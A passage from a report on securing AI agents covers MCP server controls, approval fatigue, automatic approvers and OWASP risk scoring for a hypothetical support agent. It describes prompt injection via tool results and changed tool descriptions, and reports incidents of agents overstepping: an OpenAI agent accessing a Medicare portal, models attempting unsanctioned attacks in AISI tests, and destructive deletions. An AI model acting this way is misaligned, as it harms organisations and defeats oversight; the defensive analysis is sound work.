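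9. Scan the network for MCP servers that are open, outdated or unapproved.

For the support agent, the outgoing proxy is much more useful than a signature, because it can block a leak after the model has followed an injection. A signature shows that a message came from the courier's server unaltered, which doesn't help if the hostile text comes from that server or from a delivery note it passes on. Restricting destinations also works against attacks that don't need a model. According to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, Google fixed the redirect flaw in its database toolbox by adding lists of permitted address ranges and blocking unsafe ones.

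The sheet supports its advice with cases. In one, users had given a GitHub server access to all their repositories, so a malicious or compromised tool could copy private content into a public repository. This is good evidence for narrow permissions. But the NSA doesn't estimate how common any of the eight weaknesses is, and it gives no count to support its statement that many products omit authentication.

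### Approved servers and frozen code

The simplest control against lookalike servers is a list of the servers that agents may use. The NSA suggests that companies keep an internal registry and add servers to it after reviewing them. A public registry mostly helps people find servers, and a listing there doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has checked the code.

Platform owners can set stricter conditions. Stanley's *MCP security isn’t inevitable* describes Microsoft's plans for a Windows registry that would require signed code, declared privileges, security testing and no silent changes to tool definitions. A signature identifies the publisher and lets the platform withdraw a server later, but it doesn't show that the code is harmless. A signature on a package also doesn't cover software running on a provider's own machines.

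Approval of a local server should cover the command that starts it. The Model Context Protocol's guidance requires any client with one-click installation to show the whole command, mark it as potentially dangerous and wait for the user's approval.

Approving one version of an MCP server doesn't guarantee that its code stays the same. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports on tests at the security vendor Corelight, where a workstation was set to run one exact release of an MCP server. Over five weeks, it ran that release with 15 different sets of underlying packages. The launcher did not use the project's lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, and downloaded newer versions instead. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed.

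Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, about two thirds, the recommended installation would fetch packages from a public registry at each launch, installation or build. The sample isn't random and Corelight is a vendor, so the share may not hold for MCP servers in general. A company can easily check its own configuration files to see whether its servers do this.

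Corelight also tested a remedy by installing five servers once from their lock files, turning off updates and launching them directly. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their package lists never changed. But frozen code gets old. In one server, 40 packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those packages mattered for security. Unless someone reviews updates and freezes the server again, the company replaces the risk of a hijacked update with the risk of a known flaw.

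### Fixing a tool's definition by hash

To stop rug pulls, the host computes a hash of each tool's name, description, parameters and annotations when an employee approves the tool. It recomputes the hash whenever it fetches the list of tools. If the hash has changed, the host withholds the tool and shows the employee the old and new text.

The check has to happen before the new definition enters the context window. Shadowing works without any call to the malicious tool, so a host that compares hashes only when the model calls a tool would catch the change too late. Trail of Bits, a security company, offers mcp-context-protector, which locks tool descriptions at first use and prevents unauthorised changes.

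Hashing would have caught a case described by the NSA, in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that also had access to a user's WhatsApp messages. The server supplied a harmless description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use, and the agent then leaked the messages.

Hashing doesn't help if the description was already hostile when the employee first approved it. It also can't detect a server that changes what a tool does but keeps its description. And every harmless edit triggers a review. The servers in Stein's study offered about nine tools each on average, so a company with ten such servers would have about 90 definitions to track. If each definition changed twice a year, an employee would get about 180 review requests, nearly all for corrected spelling or a new optional field, and might stop reading them.

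### Gateways, scanners and how widely companies use MCP

A *gateway* is a server that sits between a company's agents and its MCP servers and can inspect, refuse or record each call. Before July, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, gateways had difficulty doing this because they had to reconstruct the session's contents to decide whether one call from one agent for one user was authorised. Under the new rules each request is self-contained, and according to Model Context Protocol's announcement, gateways can authorise calls using two headers that give the method and the tool's name.

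The gateway often can't decide whether to allow a call from the tool's name alone. A header can show that an agent is calling `find_customers`, but the number of customers requested is normally in the body. A server's developers can mark certain parameters for copying into headers, but they shouldn't mark personal data, because other equipment on the network can read headers. To enforce most limits on amounts or records, the gateway has to read the whole request. Calls to a local server over stdio may never cross the network, so the host has to check them.

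InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues that a gateway alone can't secure a deployment, and adds controls on tool execution, management systems, outgoing connections and the meaning of what passes through. The NSA considers MCP-aware security proxies limited and still maturing, and advises care when they handle sensitive data.

Vendors' announcements don't show how well such products work. Help Net Security's *Radware MCP Server Protection monitors agent activity and guards against protocol abuse* (2026) lists what one new product is designed to detect but gives no detection rates. The NSA names four scanners, MCP Scanner, Ramparts, CyberMCP and Proximity, also without rates. In independent tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attackers usually beat the filters, which gives some reason to doubt any product that relies on recognising hostile text. Those results don't apply to a scanner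 that looks for servers that don't require a login, which is a much easier task.

The same Help Net Security article cites a survey by the vendor Stacklok in which nearly half of software companies used MCP in production, and 19% of all respondents reported "broad production". Other industries may be well behind. Use of controls is harder to measure, but Model Context Protocol's March blog post reports that about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server. Many of the others presumably need write access, so leaving the mode off isn't necessarily careless.

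### One lookup and one bulk export

A *default-deny* check refuses every call that no rule permits. Suppose the company runs an MCP server in front of its customer database, and the support agent may look up the customer on the open ticket. The policy might look like this:

```
agent: support-agent
default: deny
allow:
  - server: customers.shop.example
    tool: find_customers
    conditions:
      customer_id: same as open ticket
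      max_records: 1
```

A customer asks about a late kettle delivery, and the model proposes looking up that customer's record. Then a stranger's email leads the model to request the whole customer list.

| Check | Lookup | Bulk export |
|---|---|---|
| Is the server on the approved list? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the tool's definition match its stored hash? | Yes | Yes |
| May this agent use this tool? | Yes | Yes |
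| Does the customer match the open ticket? | Yes, C-1043 | No, all customers |
| Is the number of records within the limit? | Yes, 1 | No, 5,000 |
| Decision | Allowed | Refused |

Both calls use the same tool, so a rule based only on tool names would have allowed the export. Ordinary software has to supply the customer number from the ticket system. If the model supplied it, the stranger's email could influence the number the policy checks the request against.

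The match with the ticket also stops an attacker from making 5,000 separate lookups. Without it, an agent limited to one record per call and 30 calls an hour could still copy the whole list in about a week. A forged sender address might get past the match if the ticket system identifies customers by email, but the attacker would reach only one record per ticket.

Denying by default matters because a server's tools can change. If the database server adds a tool called `download_all`, the policy above blocks it until somebody permits it, whereas a list of forbidden tools would let the agent use it until somebody noticed and added it to the list. However, the check will also refuse some reasonable requests, such as a lookup for a customer with two accounts, and staff will have to handle those.

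The check can run in the host, the gateway or the MCP server. The Agentic AI Foundation separates this check from login. The authorization server establishes who the caller is and what permissions it has, while the MCP server decides whether the token is valid there and whether policy allows each call. A valid token with a scope for reading customer data would have passed in both cases.

### What each control leaves open

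| Control | Weakness it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens bound to one server | A token stolen from one service works at another | The token still works at its own server until it expires |
| Consent for each client | An attacker's client reuses an old approval | An employee may approve the attacker's client |
| Narrow scopes | A token permits far more than the task needs | Misuse within the scope |
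| Handles tied to a user | A stranger opens someone else's claim | Servers without a login can't check the user |
| Approved list and signing | Lookalike or unreviewed servers | An approved operator can turn malicious |
| Full command shown at installation | Harmful start-up commands | Harmful code inside the server |
| Frozen packages | A hijacked update | Known flaws in old code |
| Definition hashes | Descriptions that change after approval | Text that was hostile from the start |
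| Separate agents for sensitive tools | One server's description misdirects another's tool | Tasks that need both servers |
| Default-deny check | Unapproved tools and excessive requests | Harmful calls within the limits |
| Permitted destinations | Leaks to unknown sites and redirects to internal systems | Leaks to a permitted site |

None of these controls stops an approved tool from returning hostile text. A genuine server with an unchanged description can still return a delivery note that contains a stranger's instructions.

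The company can reduce the free text that tools return. An MCP tool can declare an *output schema*, which sets the form of its results. If the courier's schema allows only a date and one of five delivery statuses, no field can hold text written by a stranger. Servers must follow any schema they declare, and clients should check that they do. But the specification recommends that servers repeat structured results as ordinary text for older clients, so the host has to discard that copy. An output schema also can't protect a support agent that needs to read the delivery note.

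Another option is to tighten the rules once an agent has read outside text. Model Context Protocol's March post suggests a host could treat the session as *tainted* from then on and require approval for any action that might send data out. Tool annotations could help identify tools that bring in outside text. But the post warns that guarantees require network controls or isolation.

The support agent reads a stranger's email at the start of nearly every ticket, so nearly every session would be tainted. Even a parcel lookup would need approval because it sends data to the courier, and waiting for these approvals would make the agent very slow. The company could exempt lookups if ordinary software checks that the parcel number belongs to the order on the ticket. Checking only the format, such as requiring 12 digits, would be too weak because an injected instruction could put a customer's phone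 number in the same field.

### Is the protocol at fault?

The NSA puts much of the blame on MCP's design, which it calls "flexible and underspecified", and argues that MCP spread faster than its security model developed. The MCP specification has many binding rules on tokens and several on tools, so Syed Anas Mohiuddin's IETF draft on protocol pivoting is wrong to claim that the specification has no normative security requirements. A fairer criticism is that the token rules apply only to products that choose to support authorization, and that a client can skip most of the checks that would protect its user.

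The maintainers reply that a protocol can't secure the programs it connects. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, they take responsibility for flaws in the specification and its official software kits, including login bypasses and leaked tokens. They don't count a malicious local server's power over its client as a flaw, because anyone who runs the server has already let it execute code. Companies that want to restrict a local server have to isolate it themselves. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that the July release moved critical security duties further towards developers and platform operators.

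CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from an industry coalition, falls between these two. It gives guidance for current products and identifies where the protocol may need to change.

The maintainers are right about hostile text, because no message format can make a model ignore an instruction in a delivery note. Their argument is weaker for changed tool descriptions. The specification could require hosts to ask for approval again when a tool's definition changes, as it already requires them not to rely on annotations from untrusted servers. Some developers would ignore the rule, but buyers could reject products that break it. Until then, a company can test a host before buying it by approving a tool on a test server, changing one sentence of the tool's description, and checking whether the host asks for approval again.

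## Running without a person watching

The support agent's fifth extension is that it now runs overnight. Customers write at all hours, but the staff go home at eight. From 8 p.m. to 8 a.m., the company now lets the support agent send replies and the billing agent pay refunds of up to £100 without an employee's approval. Someone looks through the log the next day.

When an agent runs unattended, nobody approves its actions beforehand or watches it work, and nobody reviews the results until later.

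### Approval, monitoring and review

Approval is the only one of these safeguards that can prevent even the first harmful action. Without it, a false refund leaves the company's account as soon as the billing agent requests it. Monitoring can't bring that refund back, but a person who notices it can stop the agent before it pays more. Review comes too late to stop anything in the run, but it lets the company warn customers, try to recover money and fix the cause. Delaying the review gives the damage more time to spread.

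A company can drop one safeguard and keep the others. A developer who turns off permission prompts but watches the screen is still monitoring the agent. When an agent runs overnight, a manager can still have to approve every refund, even if nobody sees the agent's other actions until morning.

Narayanan and Nagaraj put human oversight on a five-step scale, which mixes the three:

| Step | Oversight | Before | During | After |
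|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person approves every action | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
| 2 | Actions go ahead after a timeout unless a person intervenes | Only if someone reacts in time | Yes | Not specified |
| 3 | A person reads the collected logs every day | No | No | Daily |
| 4 | The system passes exceptions to a person | Exceptions | Exceptions | Exceptions |
| 5 | Nobody reviews individual actions | No | No | No |

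The support agent's new arrangement is step 3. If the company held refunds until a manager approved them but read the log only once a month, no step would describe that arrangement, so it is better to ask about each safeguard separately.

### A night at 120 actions an hour

A simple model shows why delay matters:

harmful actions = actions per hour × harmful share × hours until stopped

Suppose the agent takes 120 actions an hour and 1% of them are harmful. Over a 12-hour night, it would take an average of 120 × 0.01 × 12 = 14.4 harmful actions. If something stops the agent within 10 minutes, the average is at most 120 × 0.01 × 1/6 = 0.2.

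The second figure is a little misleading. In 10 minutes the agent takes only 20 actions, so probably nothing has gone wrong and nobody has a reason to stop it. The first harmful action comes after about 50 minutes on average. If someone notices it and stops the agent 10 minutes later, the expected total is 1.2 harmful actions, the first plus another 0.2 in those 10 minutes. Fast monitoring therefore prevents about 13 of the 14.4 harmful actions, but only approval could have prevented the first.

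Both inputs are invented, and the model assumes that harmful actions occur at a steady rate, although real ones tend to come in bunches. For example, a false courier address in the agent's memory could make every reply about a late parcel wrong. The model also counts a rude email and a deleted database equally.

### How often people catch a dangerous action

Someone approving every action at this pace would get a prompt every 30 seconds, or 1,440 in a night. The best data on how people handle such prompts come from coding agents, many of which ask before they run a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of prompts, and describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate had reached 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude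 Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only 1% were harmful. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment, hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured.

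They rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An employee approving the support agent's actions would reach the fiftieth prompt in 25 minutes.

The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't harm them, and people protecting their own files might do better. But the stakes were equally low throughout each session, so low stakes don't easily explain why the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make an automatic approver the default.

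Many users have stopped relying on permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Without automatic approval, those users would probably run the agent with no approval step.

People seem to think harder about larger questions. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before starting work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many rejections are probably about preference, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch problems. Even so, a company would probably get more careful answers by asking an employee to approve one plan for the agent's overnight work than by asking about each step.

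### What people do when they interrupt

People can also supervise an agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

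Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from the same data, that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, because experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often but still let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

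In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted an agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the top five reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped one. This is good evidence that people keep agents on task, but weaker evidence that they catch harm.

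The data also comes from people who were at their desks. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only the longest 0.1% ran for around 45 minutes or more, whereas an overnight run can last 12 hours.

Agents can also ask for help, and Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a scheduled run that needs a person's decision waits until someone opens the session and responds. A customer who sends the support agent an unusual request at night, when nobody is there to answer the agent, would therefore hear back in the morning, which is usually fine.

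### Automatic approval

An *automatic approver* is software that decides whether an agent's proposed action may go ahead. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, described earlier as a defence against injection, also checks whether an action goes beyond what the user asked for.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the case before deciding. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

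The two-stage system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to have its history overwritten.

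One reason to give this job to a separate judge is that a model can recognise a risk as a reviewer and still take it while working on a task. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this by testing models from 2024 on 328 risky situations, though the rates they found are now out of date. The models recognised over 98% of the risks from a short description and 78% on average from a log of the agent's actions. When the same models acted as the agent, they behaved safely only 13% of the time. Adding a verifier built on the same model cut risky actions by 55.3%.

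Results for auto mode depend on the test. It blocked 89% of the commands that Anthropic had shown to its human testers. After Anthropic strengthened it, auto mode missed 7% of the synthetic attacks used by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, though Anthropic had already seen some of those attacks. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test of 128 ambiguous requests about running software systems, in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many of these were file edits inside the project, which auto mode's classifier never checks.

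Applying each rate to the 14.4 harmful actions in the example gives a sense of the range:

| Approver and test | Dangerous actions caught | Harmful actions left per night |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 14.4 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 13.7 |
| Person, whole experiment | 13.6% | 12.4 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests | 19% | 11.7 |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases | 83% | 2.4 |
| Auto mode, same commands as the testers | 89% | 1.6 |
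| Auto mode, Apollo's synthetic attacks | 93% | 1.0 |

Only the experiment with 1,053 testers compares people and software on the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people blocked six that auto mode allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the 89% auto mode caught alone.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the kind of work they were doing may explain some of the difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

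### Judging a command by its effects

An approver that reads only the text of a command can miss what the command does. `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but a project's build file could make it delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reports the changes to a separate model. If that model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

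To test it, the researchers made 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each with a task that had the same request and command but used a harmless tool.

| System | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's approver, without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
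| Caper's approver, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode result comes from Claude Code's own software, but the classifier ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so Anthropic's version might do better. The comparison within Caper is more informative. The same model blocked most of the harmless twins when it had to predict what a command would do, but almost none when it was given the result. A decision took about three seconds, roughly the same with or without the report.

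On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, compared with 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without approval. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to Caper. The method also works only for actions that a company can try out in isolation, which rules out the support agent's emails to customers because they can't be taken back once sent.

### Accidental deletions

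Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' mistakes, and no attacker was involved in the deletions it records. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent searched the shared server for matching names and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

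In a later and much larger case, an agent in a long session tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the small units in which a computing cluster runs its software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Anthropic says auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

A monitor who needs 10 minutes to react can't stop a command like that, because a single action does all the damage. Readers can't tell from the log how common such mistakes are, because Anthropic published a few examples to explain its product and didn't say how many sessions they came from.

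### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was running the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

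| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

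OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed billions of past evaluation and training runs. The agency's systems didn't detect the access either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent read patient records, personal information or credentials. It later told an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

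The delay model doesn't fit this case well, because the late discovery may not have let the agent do anything more. But it did leave a weakness open to anyone else who found it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that security staff at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, propose measuring this kind of exposure in minutes. Medicare's portal was exposed for roughly 127,000 minutes between the access and the confirmation.

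### AISI's 122 runs

A month later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem but found it much sooner. It was testing how well agents could solve a cyber security challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project.

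Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that AISI tested seven models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access on and cyber misuse filters disabled. The 8% of runs that went wrong therefore can't be used to estimate how often a support agent would act harmfully, since a support agent has filters and no instructions to break into anything. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, says the attempts failed and, as far as the institute knows, caused no harm.

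The activity ran from 25 to 28 July. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, according to Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026), and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. Most of the delay, up to three days, came before the discovery. Better monitoring could therefore have shortened the incident by days, compared with minutes for a faster response.

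In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A postmortem linked in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* cited a lack of visibility into what the agents were doing.

### Approving only what is hard to undo

People tire after a few dozen approval prompts, so a company should ask them to approve only actions that are costly or irreversible. The Frontier Model Forum recommends confirmation for these actions and warns that oversight can be an illusion when users click through approvals.

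In Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, about 12 of the support agent's 1,440 actions in a night would need approval. But Claude classified the calls, and almost half of them came from software engineering, where a developer can undo most changes. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the support agent does at the end of nearly every ticket.

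The company could instead divide the agent's actions by impact. The agent would send routine replies at night, and ordinary software would hold every refund until an employee arrives. Checking twenty refunds against the original emails is a manageable morning task. The security staff at Amazon and SANS would send high-impact actions to a person regardless of how confident the system is, which makes sense because a deceived agent can be very confident.

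The rule has to sit in software that a stranger's email can't influence, such as the policy check on tool calls described earlier.

### Sandboxes and reversible actions

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Claude Code's sandbox, which lets commands write only to the folder where the user started the agent and to its subfolders. Within those limits, the agent can work with fewer prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends an isolated environment even when auto mode is on.

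Sandboxes suit coding agents better than support agents. A developer can copy a project into a sandbox, let the agent work all night, and inspect the result before using it. A support agent needs access to the inbox, the customer database and the payment system, so a sandbox can only block its access to other systems.

Companies can make some actions reversible. Deleted records can go to an archive for 30 days, and the mail system can hold each reply for half an hour before sending it. Someone who stops the agent 10 minutes after it writes a bad reply can then still cancel that reply. Backups help only if the agent can't access them with its credentials. Otherwise, an agent that can delete the database could delete the backups too.

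Undoing an action is less reliable than blocking it. Restoring files, for example, cannot recover a password that has already left the machine. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, which shows the agent what each command changed and lets it reverse the change. With YoloFS, 21.2% of SABER tasks still ended in harm, slightly more than with no approval.

### Limits, alerts and stop switches

A time limit reduces the last factor in the delay model. If the agent shuts down after two hours unless someone renews the run, the expected number of harmful actions falls from 14.4 to 2.4, but customers who write at midnight get no reply. A spending limit disrupts service less. If the agent can refund at most £500 a night in total, the company's nightly refund losses can't exceed that amount, however many false claims arrive.

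A limit on blocked actions can stop an agent that keeps attempting them. Claude Code's auto mode returns control to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In command-line runs, where there is nobody to ask, it ends the process. At the 0.4% rate, the support agent's 1,440 actions would produce about six mistaken blocks a night, so the limit of 20 would seldom interrupt legitimate work. But it wouldn't stop harmful actions that the classifier allows.

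Someone has to be available to read the alerts. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and an alert about the support agent would also sit unread if it went to a mailbox that nobody opens before eight. The company would also have to learn what normal activity looks like. The Amazon and SANS guidance recommends collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the alerts, and the agent would already be running during that time.

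For urgent cases, the guidance recommends *circuit breakers*, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. For the billing agent, a sensible threshold might be more than five refunds in 10 minutes. A faulty batch of kettles could also lead to that many legitimate refunds, and customers would then have to wait until morning for their money.

A *stop switch* does the same on a person's command. It should cancel the agent's credentials, end its sessions, block its outgoing traffic and turn off its tools, all from a system the agent can't access. An instruction in the prompt to stop when told isn't a stop switch, because the model may not follow it. Stopping only the support agent also isn't enough if its requests are still in the billing agent's queue.

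The company can test all this before the first unattended night. It can have an employee send a harmless fake refund request at three in the morning that should raise an alert, then measure how long both agents take to stop. If they take 40 minutes, the delay model should use that figure.

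## How risk ratings count these features

The support agent now has all five features, and the company has to decide whether to keep it running and what to fix first. A risk rating gives each system a number or tier that managers can compare when making these decisions. Rating schemes count many of the same features but combine them differently, so the same agent can be rated in the middle of one scale and at the top of another.

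### The AIVSS formula

The most detailed scheme is OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026) announced the current version, 0.8, on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the security vendor Spektion still cited that version in the middle of the year.

AIVSS rates one flaw in one agent. It takes the flaw's CVSS v4.0 score and adds to it for features of the agent that could make the flaw more harmful. OWASP gives the example of a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the results to a competitor.

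The assessor scores ten factors as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full), adds them up and calculates

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first bracket is the gap between the CVSS score and the top of the scale, and the factor sum determines how much of that gap the uplift fills. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP uses 0.97 by default, arguing that a demonstrated attack is nearly as bad as one already in use because many exploits against agents are ordinary sentences that anyone can copy.

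The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The result, rounded to one decimal place, is rated Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

### Scoring the support agent

Suppose hostile text in a ticket can steer the support agent. Assume this flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0 and a threat multiplier of 0.97, with no credit for defences. The factor values below come from applying OWASP's rubric to the original agent, and then to the same agent with memory, delegation, MCP connections and unattended operation.

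| Factor | What it measures | At the start | Extended | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without a person's approval | 0 | 1 | Sends replies and pays refunds overnight |
| Tools | Breadth and power of tools | 0.5 | 1 | Connects to another company's MCP server |
| Language | Natural language drives its actions | 1 | 1 | |
| Context | Signals from its surroundings drive decisions | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
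| Non-determinism | The same input can lead to different actions | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Opacity | Difficulty of tracing why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Persistence | Memory between sessions | 0 | 1 | Keeps notes on past customers |
| Identity | Changing roles or permissions while running | 0 | 0 | |
| Multi-agent | Coordination with other agents | 0 | 0.5 | Works with one known billing agent |
| Self-modification | Changing its own prompts, tools or code | 0 | 0 | |
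| **Sum** | | **3.0** | **6.0** | |

The agent initially scores 6.0 + 4.0 × 0.30 × 0.97 = 7.164, which rounds to 7.2. Adding memory raises this to 7.6, then delegation raises it to 7.7, MCP to 7.9 and unattended operation to 8.3. The extended agent's unrounded score is 6.0 + 4.0 × 0.60 × 0.97 = 8.328. All of these scores are rated High.

Another assessor could reasonably choose different values. OWASP reserves a full score on tools for "broad, high-authority tools", so a parcel tracker behind a default-deny check might get only 0.5, which would lower the final score to 8.1. But the billing agent acts with an employee's authority through exchanged tokens, so the identity factor could be 0.5, which would raise the final score to 8.5. Both scores are in the High band.

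The public inbox isn't in the table because none of the ten factors covers who can write what the agent reads. The language factor comes closest, but it is already 1 when only employees enter tickets. Internet exposure is instead part of the CVSS score, which reflects whether an attacker can reach the system over a network, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether another person has to take part. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the agent is on the internet and the attacker doesn't have to log in.

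If the inbox raises the base score from 6.0 to 8.0, the extended agent scores 8.0 + 2.0 × 0.60 × 0.97 = 9.164, or 9.2, rated Critical. The two-point increase is an assumption, and a company would have to calculate its own from the CVSS metrics. A team that reassessed only the ten factors after opening the inbox would miss the increase in the base score.

### Equal weights and ranked categories

Every factor has the same weight. Connecting the support agent to an agent that can pay refunds raises the sum by 0.5, and so does letting its logs deteriorate from partial to useless, though few managers would consider the two changes equally serious.

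Assessors can also count the refunds in the CVSS score, because OWASP tells them to include the harm to every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools and delegation chains. But then delegation counts twice, once in the CVSS score and once in the multi-agent factor. In OWASP's example of an exploited orchestrator, the CVSS score is 9.4 partly because the orchestrator controls other agents, and the multi-agent factor is 1 for the same reason.

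A survey of OWASP's own contributors gives some grounds for unequal weights. OWASP concludes from the answers that autonomy, authorization boundaries and connections to real-world systems contribute most to perceived severity, while other risks act as accelerants. It also says the survey justifies a "weighted" approach, but the formula contains no weights. A separate table lists the most influential factors for each type of risk, such as persistence, context and opacity for memory manipulation. The table helps a company decide what to fix but doesn't affect the score.

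Adding the factors is also a problem because the values 0, 0.5 and 1 are ranked categories, like "small, medium, large", so two partial scores don't necessarily equal one full score. An agent that can edit its own prompts and coordinates with one other agent gets the same sum as an agent with long-term memory, although nobody has shown that the two are equally risky.

OWASP warns that a step from 5.0 to 6.0 in the final score doesn't represent the same increase in harm as a step from 9.0 to 10.0, and that users shouldn't average scores across flaws. It advises them to go by severity band and treat scores within the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent. A difference that crosses a band boundary, such as 6.8 against 7.2, should still count.

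This advice is sensible about false precision, but it would have the company treat both versions of the support agent as equally urgent, because their scores of 7.2 and 8.3 are both High. An agent that drafts replies for an employee to check would get the same priority as one that remembers, delegates and pays refunds unattended at night. The company would learn more from the ten factor values than from the band.

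### Little room above a high base

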